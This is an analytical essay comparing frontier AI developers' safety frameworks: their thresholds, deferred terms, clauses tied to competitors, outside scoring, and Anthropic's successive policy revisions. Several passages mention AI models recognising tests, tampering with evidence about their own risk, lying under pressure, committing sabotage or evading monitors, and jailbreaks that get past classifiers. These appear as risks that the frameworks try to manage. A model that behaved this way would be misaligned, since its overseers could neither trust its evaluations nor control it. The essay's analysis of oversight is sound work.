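By mid-2025, several developers had put clauses about rivals into their frameworks. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another company released a comparable model without similar protections, but it first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had a similar clause, under which it would also press for regulation. Google said that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organizations did the same.

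These companies wrote their clauses in advance, so outsiders can ask whether the stated conditions have been met. A company that has not yet set its threshold can make the same concession to competition without telling anyone.

### Comparing the costs

A company can compare the risk of setting a bad threshold with the risk of having none. In an invented example, a threshold set today has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong threshold causes a loss of 10, for example by delaying useful and harmless models. The expected loss from setting it now is therefore 6. If the company waits, it will find the right threshold, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger arrives first and causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 10, so the company should set the threshold now, even though it will probably get it wrong.

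The choice flips if the danger is less likely to arrive first. At 6 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is also 6, and below that, waiting is better. In general, waiting pays when:

*chance that the danger arrives first < (chance that an early threshold is wrong × loss if it is wrong) ÷ loss if the danger arrives first*

If the harm from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance would fall to 0.6 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about how unreliable early thresholds are but disagree about whether to defer setting them, because they differ about how near or severe the danger is.

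The length of the wait matters for the same reason. If the danger has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each quarter, the total chance is about 5.9 per cent after three quarters and 7.8 per cent after four. A company that needs nine months to find the right threshold should wait, but one that needs a year should not.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that a threshold fixed now prevents the catastrophe even when the threshold is wrong. That is plausible if the threshold is too strict, but less so if it is too lenient or measures the wrong ability. If a wrong threshold never prevented the catastrophe, fixing it now would add an expected loss of 6 (60 per cent of 10 per cent of 100). The total would then be 12, and waiting would be better. Fixing the threshold now is better than waiting only if a wrong threshold would still prevent the catastrophe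 more than a third of the time.

The calculation also assumes a company that waits will get the threshold right, which is doubtful if it writes the threshold just before a launch. If the later threshold has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, with the same loss of 10, the break-even chance falls from 6 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The losses also fall on different people. If the company bears the whole loss from a wrong threshold but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, its expected loss is 1 from waiting and 6 from acting now. It would prefer to wait unless the chance that the danger arrives first was above 60 per cent. For society as a whole, the break-even chance is still 6 per cent.

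Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. A company that wants to wait has an incentive to estimate that the danger is remote, and it often has the best access to the evidence.

### A provisional threshold with a date

A company could also publish its best guess now and commit to revising it on a fixed date. Governments did something similar with the Montreal Protocol, setting limits in 1987 and tightening them three years later.

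Pistillo proposes a related sequence for the AI industry. Developers would first agree on a preliminary list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something catastrophic. They could start immediately through the Frontier Model Forum. Formal standards bodies would refine the list later, since the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard. Pistillo argues that experts can begin with the parts they agree on, in response to the objection that researchers understand AI capabilities too poorly to write such a list and that new models would soon make it obsolete. The computer industry has done this before, when a consortium developed an energy-efficiency test for servers that later became part of an international standard.

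We can use the earlier numbers to work out what a revision date is worth if we make three more assumptions: the loss of 10 from a wrong threshold builds up evenly over four years, the company can find the right threshold in one year, and a wrong threshold still stops the danger half the time. The 10 per cent chance of danger applies to the first year, and the table leaves out any danger after that.

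| What the company does | Expected loss from a wrong threshold | Expected loss from danger in the first year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a threshold for four years | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Waits a year, then sets the right threshold | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sets a provisional threshold and corrects it after a year | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The provisional threshold does best because it gives some protection during the first year, and a mistake lasts one year instead of four. The advantage would shrink if revisions were expensive or frequent changes made it hard for the company to plan its safeguards.

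If the company never revises the threshold, the total returns to 9. If it ignores the threshold during the first year, the total is 10, the same as for waiting. On these numbers, a provisional threshold that fails is no worse than waiting. In practice, an ignored threshold could be worse than none, because outsiders may believe it protects them.

Provisional numbers sometimes become permanent. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted several hundred existing limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, to have something in force quickly. It tried to update many of them in 1989, but a federal court threw out the changes in 1992 because the agency had not justified the new limit for each substance. Most of the 1971 limits still apply.

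A company can change its own threshold much more easily, so the greater risk is that it will keep a lenient one. It loses nothing by missing the revision date if the provisional threshold is lenient, whereas a strict threshold gives it a commercial reason to gather evidence that would justify a replacement. A clause that automatically tightened a lenient threshold on the revision date would have a similar effect.

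But employees are more likely to ignore a threshold that is too strict. If it stops models that everyone involved considers harmless, they will get used to granting exceptions, and another exception will seem routine when a dangerous model arrives. The company could reduce this problem by, for example, requiring extra testing and a published explanation when a model crosses the provisional threshold, and stopping its release only at a higher score.

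For some risks, developers may be unable to set even a rough number. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that developers had no established way to assess dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing goals of its own or rapidly improving itself. A percentage chosen for such a risk would be close to arbitrary. But a company can set a date by which it will name a test, and a default rule that applies until then.

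## What have AI developers fixed, and what have they left open?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each written at least one precise threshold, but for different things. The clearest number in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* is a pass mark for hacking tests, and the clearest in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

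The table below uses those two texts. OpenAI's terms date from April 2025, xAI's from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Later revisions may have changed some of them.

| Developer | Most precise threshold | Least precise threshold | Are safeguards specified in advance? | Who decides | Who may amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research automation doubles the pace of progress | AI systems that are "highly relied on" and could plausibly commit sabotage | For basic weapons risks, yes; for higher levels, mostly goals and research projects | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
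| OpenAI | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | "Meaningful" help to novices making known weapons | Security for "high" risk, yes; for "critical" risk, no, and development halts until they are | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee may reverse | Company leadership, on an internal safety group's advice |
| Google DeepMind | AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Help with cyberattacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Recommended security levels, yes; other safeguards case by case | Internal governance bodies | Google |
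| Meta | 75% success on simple hacking challenges, which triggers harder tests | Catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels" | Partly, with example refusal rates for biology | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The same director, under the Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | An imminent "significantly harmful event" | Filters for weapons questions, yes; otherwise in general terms | Staff whom xAI names as "risk owners" | xAI |

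None of the five needs an outsider's consent to change its framework.

### What the precise thresholds settle

Meta starts its hacking tests with simple challenges, such as breaking into one weakly defended computer, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

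The model gets ten attempts, so it can reach this mark while failing most of the time. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge on 13 per cent of them has about a 75 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). This makes the mark a sensitive alarm. The provisional rating is also a good default, because Meta cannot release the model sooner by putting off the harder tests.

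Those harder tests leave more to judgment. A model can get a "high" rating by breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, which testers can observe. It can also get one by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software, but then someone has to decide whether attacks using that flaw would plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI. A company would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach it if AI progress doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

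Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. OpenAI's "critical" level required progress at five times its 2024 pace. If automation tripled the pace, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, but OpenAI would not have reached "critical" on this measure. The two companies use different baselines, so the multiples are only roughly comparable.

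Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The July change dealt with a case where AI speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The threshold also proved difficult to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, according to the company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.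 A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

These statements are compatible, because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Although METR had access to extensive confidential data, its finding still leaves nearly four months in which the threshold may already have been crossed. The detailed definition narrowed the argument to a specific question but did not provide a test that could answer it.

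A precise threshold is not necessarily a strict one. As an example of what it would accept before release, Meta says a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the questions in a test about biological weapons, or at least 40 per cent when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions under attack. Meta says it may raise the figures for more dangerous models. Publishing the figures at least lets critics argue that they are too low.

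### Missing terms and soft terms

Short phrases show the difference between a deferred term and discretionary language most clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected such models to need its ASL-4 safeguards, and planned to describe those "in a future update". It thus identified what was missing, and it set a deadline by promising to specify the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

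Meta's rule for protecting the weights of a model at its "critical" risk level is to tighten access "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". If Meta chose a weaker measure because a stronger one was too expensive, it could still say that it had followed this rule. Oddly, Meta does not attach the same condition to the equivalent rule for "high" risk models, which are less dangerous.

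xAI's 2025 framework used discretionary language for its response to an emergency. If the company learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event, it "may" take steps to prevent it, possibly including a temporary shutdown of its system. Companies do need some discretion in emergencies, since shutting down a system could itself cause harm. But xAI could have promised to decide within a certain time, or to explain its decision afterwards, without settling the decision in advance.

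Meta's document includes the 75 per cent pass mark but sets no threshold for AI-enabled scams. Meta says it will study what currently limits criminals, design tests for the abilities that could remove those limits, and then set thresholds, but it gives no date.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows how a default rule can make it safer to defer a decision. The framework did not specify safeguards for models at the "critical" level, but it required OpenAI to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI could still amend the rule or decide that a model fell short of "critical".

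For future models, Anthropic has largely stopped specifying lists of controls in advance, which it found too rigid, and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, a developer whose AI systems could commit sabotage should make "a strong argument" that the systems won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The developer can choose how to support the argument, perhaps by monitoring its models, restricting what they can do or showing that they lack the necessary skills.

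This is a standard in Kaplow's sense. It leaves room for better safeguards, but there is no longer a gap for a later list to fill. Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become more specific, but gives no date. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge the arguments. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge the company's own arguments.

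Companies may have written some terms without publishing them. Meta says it has left out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Those steps might help someone planning an attack, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has withheld a term or has not written it.

### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such systems against theft even by leading states, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies and improve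 its search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Instead, it has written commitments that apply only when its competitors are in certain positions. The two that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research.

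| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it must do with a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with one, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
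| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | No required delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgment; no required delay unless it finds the evidence above |

Another clause requires Anthropic to make a serious effort to match a safeguard adopted by a competitor if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. The clause does not require Anthropic to delay anything.

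Competition is most dangerous in the situations described in the last two rows of the table, which may also be the most common. Developers keep much of their security and testing secret, so Anthropic will rarely have strong evidence about all its rivals. If four companies were close to building such a model and Anthropic could verify the safeguards of only three, it would not have to delay. The November announcement did not change this, because meeting the threshold satisfies only half of each condition.

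Anthropic can still pause voluntarily and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

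Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, its safeguards applied unless it found that a rival's release met the conditions for relaxing them. If OpenAI was uncertain about a rival, its duty would therefore remain, whereas the same uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to proceed. But OpenAI would make the finding itself, so the difference depends on how honestly it did so.

Anthropic's approach would work better if other developers adopted it and could prove that their safeguards were strong, because each would then have to match the others. If four companies adopted the clause about strong safeguards and all had such safeguards but could not prove it, none would be bound. The Montreal Protocol also came into force only after enough states had joined, but anyone could check this by counting the ratifications.

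Companies have a reasonable case for making their promises conditional on what rivals do. A company that promises to pause regardless of its rivals may break the promise once the consequences become clear, as the example of time inconsistency suggested. A weaker promise that it will keep could be more useful. This argument is strongest for safeguards that would make a company lose its place at the frontier. It does not justify waiting for competitors before, say, naming the person responsible for a decision.

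Meta instead bases its cyber thresholds on how much cheaper or faster a model would make an attack compared with a world without frontier AI. A competitor's release therefore does not make Meta's own model look safer, which avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared a larger group of companies. They worked at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

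Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a developer of models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
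| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Each practice in the combined score appears in at least one AI company's framework, so the score is a useful reply to the complaint that nuclear safety rules are an unfair standard for a young industry. One company might still be unable to adopt them all, since a small developer might lack the staff and some practices might compete for the same budget. But the median company could go some way towards 54 per cent by copying a few of its peers' clauses.

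Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. A company may have a good reason to relax a rule, such as finding that a test measured the wrong thing. But if it does not publish a log of changes with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was justified. Anthropic publishes such a log, which makes it easier to see where it has weakened its own commitments.

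Every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is prepared to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company could instead say, for example, that it will accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model causes a thousand deaths. Without such a statement, a company's choice of safeguards implicitly sets its tolerance. If it loosened those safeguards, nobody could disprove a claim that its tolerance had not changed.

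They also found that most of the companies used discretionary language for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Companies often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. The researchers accepted that this might be pragmatic while the technology was uncertain, but said it limits what outsiders can assess before a danger appears. They concluded that the frameworks might work better as internal tools than as a way to hold the companies to account.

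The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. They depend on whether a commitment is present, not on how good it is, so a badly chosen threshold could still earn credit. Other assessors might have given different scores, although readers can check them against the published quotations.

The assessment also predates the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a policy it has since rewritten, and Meta has published a new framework with more numbers and clearer responsibilities. The new texts would not necessarily all score higher. Anthropic, for example, now promises regular risk reports but has turned some of its strongest safeguards into recommendations.

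### Why security comes before control

Developers have generally specified how they will prevent theft of their models before specifying how they will guard against harm from the models themselves. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to meet a defined security standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. For the danger that the model might pursue its own goals, Anthropic promised only a written argument that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

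In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned security measures. More than one person would have to authorize access to model weights, employees' computers would run only approved software, and Anthropic would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. But the plan had no comparable list for a model that worked against its operators.

Other companies also fixed some parts of their frameworks and left others open. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each of its main thresholds but described its approach to models that undermine human control as exploratory. OpenAI placed the risk that a model might undermine safeguards in a "research" category, which has no thresholds for triggering a response. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the twelve frameworks, and that companies mostly described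 open research questions.

One explanation is that computer security is an established profession. Banks, armed forces and technology companies have spent decades protecting valuable files, and a model's weights are one such file. An auditor can check whether one person acting alone can copy the weights. Security engineers can also prepare for a type of attacker, such as a criminal group, before the model exists, because the group's methods depend little on what it is trying to steal.

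Controlling a model is harder because the evidence comes from the model itself. A model that behaves well in a test may be harmless, or it may have recognized the test. Meta lists the ability to detect and adapt to testing among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, and calls its analysis of such risks "nascent". Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems might do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence.

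xAI's 2025 framework shows what can happen when a company sets a number anyway. It allowed deployment if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it appears to believe. Honesty matters for control, since people cannot easily supervise a system that deceives them. But a model that lied in 49 per cent of the tests would pass, and nobody has shown that crossing 50 per cent marks the point where people would start to lose control. The threshold is easy to check and tells an outsider very little about the danger.

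The reply that developers are following the state of the science is somewhat persuasive, and it also fits SaferAI's figures. Even the combined best practices score only 39 per cent on analysis, where companies need measurements that researchers have not yet developed. For example, no company had a good test for hidden goals that others could have copied.

The reply fails for governance, where the same figures show the widest gap between the median company and the best practices, at 55 percentage points. A company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a new theory of machine learning, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Risk tolerance is partly a value judgment, like the meaning of "dangerous" in the climate convention, so a company can state its limit even if it cannot measure whether it has stayed within it.

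Scientific uncertainty does not fully explain the pattern in security either. RAND has already published a description of its fourth security level, and Anthropic recommends something close to it for the industry. But Anthropic will not promise to reach that level on its own, because the work is difficult and competitors may not do the same. The remaining obstacles are meeting the standard and paying for it.

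Developers also have a commercial reason to put security first. A stolen model could help a competitor, so a company would want to protect its weights even if it did not fear a catastrophe. Restricting how its own researchers use AI has no such benefit and may slow them down. The companies have not said this themselves. It is an inference from their incentives, which would lead to the same order of priorities as the state of the science.

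Some controls on models are ordinary engineering. A company can log what its AI systems do, limit their access to sensitive files and require a person to review changes to important code. Anthropic includes comprehensive logging in its plan and suggests the other measures to the industry. These measures would limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, though they would not prove that a model is trustworthy. An auditor could check them in much the same way as the security protecting a model's weights.

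A company can set a deadline for unfinished research. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and said that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. A developer could similarly set a date by which it will test whether its monitors catch a model trained to evade them.

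## Did the missing detail arrive before it was needed?

Several of the terms that AI developers deferred have now fallen due, so we can compare what each company promised with what it delivered.

| Promise | Deadline | What arrived | Did a model get there first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Before releasing a model that needs them | Safeguards in force at the launch in May 2025 | No |
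| Anthropic: a definition of ASL-4, with warning tests | Before training an ASL-3 model | Capability thresholds in March 2025, but no warning tests | Yes, for the tests |
| Anthropic: ASL-4 safeguards | Before training or deploying a model that needs them | Nothing; Anthropic changed its method in February 2026 | Possibly, in November 2026 |
| OpenAI: safeguards for "critical" cyber risk | Before developing such a model further | Stronger controls in August 2026 | Possibly |
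| Sixteen companies at Seoul: a safety framework each | February 2025 | Ten frameworks, one of them a draft | The deadline did not depend on a model |
| Google DeepMind: putting its framework into practice | Early 2025 | A fuller framework in February 2025 | No sign of it |
| xAI: a revised version of its draft | May 2025 | A revised version in August 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 in between |

Most companies published a document on time, and Anthropic finished the safeguards it needed to launch a product. The gaps are mostly at the next level up, in the rules for models that nobody was selling yet.

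### Safeguards ready for a launch

Anthropic listed its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, well before it had a model that needed them. In October 2024 it replaced the list with two broader standards, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) restates. The first required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model. The second required strong protection against criminals and other non-state attackers who wanted to steal the model's weights.

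Anthropic published a plan alongside its broad standards, which can otherwise hide the lack of one. Under the plan, Anthropic would vet customers who needed looser restrictions. Classifiers, AI models that screen text for dangerous content, would check questions and answers as they appeared. Slower monitoring would then look for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

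Anthropic needed this detail seven months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, and its policy was to treat such a model as if it had. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article mostly critical of the company, reports that the new classifiers were in place, along with better jailbreak detection and rewards for people who found jailbreaks.

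Eight days before the launch, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The old version excluded only one kind of insider threat, "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it.

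That argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it days before a launch, and outsiders could not tell whether Opus 4 would have met the standard as it stood at the start of May.

### ASL-4: a definition without its tests

In 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete, the promise covered capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close. Both were due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model.

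Anthropic moved away from this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it narrowed the term ASL, which had covered both models and their safeguards, to cover only the safeguards. It also stopped writing specific tests into the policy. It said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it would argue that each new model was far enough below the thresholds.

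Anthropic had also spent a year trying to follow its own rules, and it admitted to four lapses:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, so they might have understated what the model could do.
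- In one area, it had not designed its tests to give the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning and the danger.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the third by tracking such gaps more systematically, but for the other three it loosened the rules by extending the interval to six months, dropping the prescribed tests and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It had decent reasons, since staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin reliably. Even so, a rule offers limited protection if the company relaxes it whenever it proves hard to follow.

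The second step came on 31 March 2025, when Anthropic wrote two thresholds into version 2.1 that it expected to require at least ASL-4 security. A model would reach one if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state weapons programme. The other concerned a dramatic acceleration in AI research. In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare tests for each level before building models at the level below.

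Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, so the old promise would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This makes sense for the levels, because if biology and AI research each have their own thresholds, there may be no single "next level" to define. But Anthropic could still have promised warning tests for each threshold separately.

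When Opus 4 came out seven weeks later, Obsolete asked what had happened to Anthropic's promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later said it had defined thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the detailed warning tests were still missing. Both were right, because Anthropic had promised thresholds and tests but delivered only the thresholds.

The lack of published tests did not necessarily make Opus 4 dangerous. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, and Obsolete offered no evidence to the contrary, but outsiders could not check the claim without the tests. Anthropic had promised them by the start of the model's training, rather than by its release. Opus 4 was probably already in training by the end of March, so the tests were probably late even before Anthropic withdrew the promise.

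Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons in the log at the back of the policy. The summary on its website described the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but did not mention the commitment it replaced.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at will, saying the board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete noted that the Trust itself seemed to be behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but the website listed only four directors. This count is weak evidence about the Trust's influence because it does not show how many of the four the Trust had chosen.

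Anthropic still owed the ASL-4 safeguards, but in February 2026 it changed its approach.

### Version 3.0 and its critics

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with the separate company plans and industry recommendations described earlier. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called this version the policy's most significant update yet.

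Anthropic's main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

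Anthropic's second reason concerned how promises affect its own staff. In Anthropic's view, one success of the old policy was that it forced people to finish difficult safety work, even when that work conflicted with commercial priorities. It wanted the new policy to have the same effect through goals that were "ambitious, yet achievable", on the view that people aren't motivated by a promise nobody expects to keep.

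In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This harm is separate from any effect on the safety of a particular model. Someone might have joined Anthropic, or opposed stricter regulation, because they believed the company would pause. They cannot easily reverse that decision, and they have less reason to believe Anthropic's next promise.

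Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, later included the policy's rewrite in a list of nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with his own list, which included support for California's Senate Bill 53, strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but Calvin's complaint was that the policy no longer required the company to do so.

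In Anthropic's defence, the old promise always had an exception. A footnote in version 2.1 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world.

In the new policy, the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It could have kept the promise and waited to see whether it needed the exception. Rewriting the policy in advance was more open than breaking it under pressure, but it also removed the constraint in cases where the exception would never have applied.

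### A moving definition of faster research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research came under the most pressure. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026.

In March 2025, the company split the threshold in two. The lower threshold was for AI that could do an entry-level researcher's work, and it required a written argument about the model's own goals.

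By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply that threshold. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. In this case, the safeguard was in place before anyone had shown that it was needed. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and introduced regular risk reports covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models.

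The higher threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, defined at first as two years' growth in effective compute within a single year. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It multiplied a 4.2-fold annual increase in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after training (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). The threshold was therefore an increase of roughly 1,000-fold in a year (35² = 1,225).

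The 2026 version replaced this fixed baseline. Anthropic now compares its progress with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The 81-fold increase in the current policy is only an illustration. It is much lower than 1,000-fold largely because it leaves out improvements made after training.

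Outsiders could have roughly checked the 2025 version, using public estimates of computing power and algorithmic progress. The new one is much harder for them to check, because it depends on Anthropic's internal measurements and its opinion of what would have happened without AI.

Readers soon found an ambiguity in version 3.0. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but their experiments were still limited by the same number of computer chips, capabilities might improve only 50 per cent faster. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate at which capabilities improve, so this example would not count.

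Anthropic thus chose the interpretation that was harder to meet, as it did again in the July revision. Both choices fit the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. But Anthropic made them as its models were approaching the threshold, when outsiders have the most reason to want someone else to make such choices.

### From "may imminently meet" to met in eight days

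In October 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had to file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors, and it amended the document twice in fifteen days. Zinner compared the three versions with the company's other statements.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic said about the pace of its research |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Early indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
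| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had previously missed an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

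A system card is a report on one model's abilities and risks. The card and the final amendment, which appeared a day apart, are about different questions, though they seem to contradict each other.

The card covers one model, Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic wrote in it that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. The decision announced the next day was based on the other way of meeting the threshold, an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress.

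Both statements can be true. Suppose AI capabilities normally rise by 10 points a year on some scale. In the year leading up to its newest model, a company gains 19 points, slightly less than double the normal rate. Its early work on the next model suggests a gain of 24 the following year. The newest model does not show a doubling, but the company now expects one.

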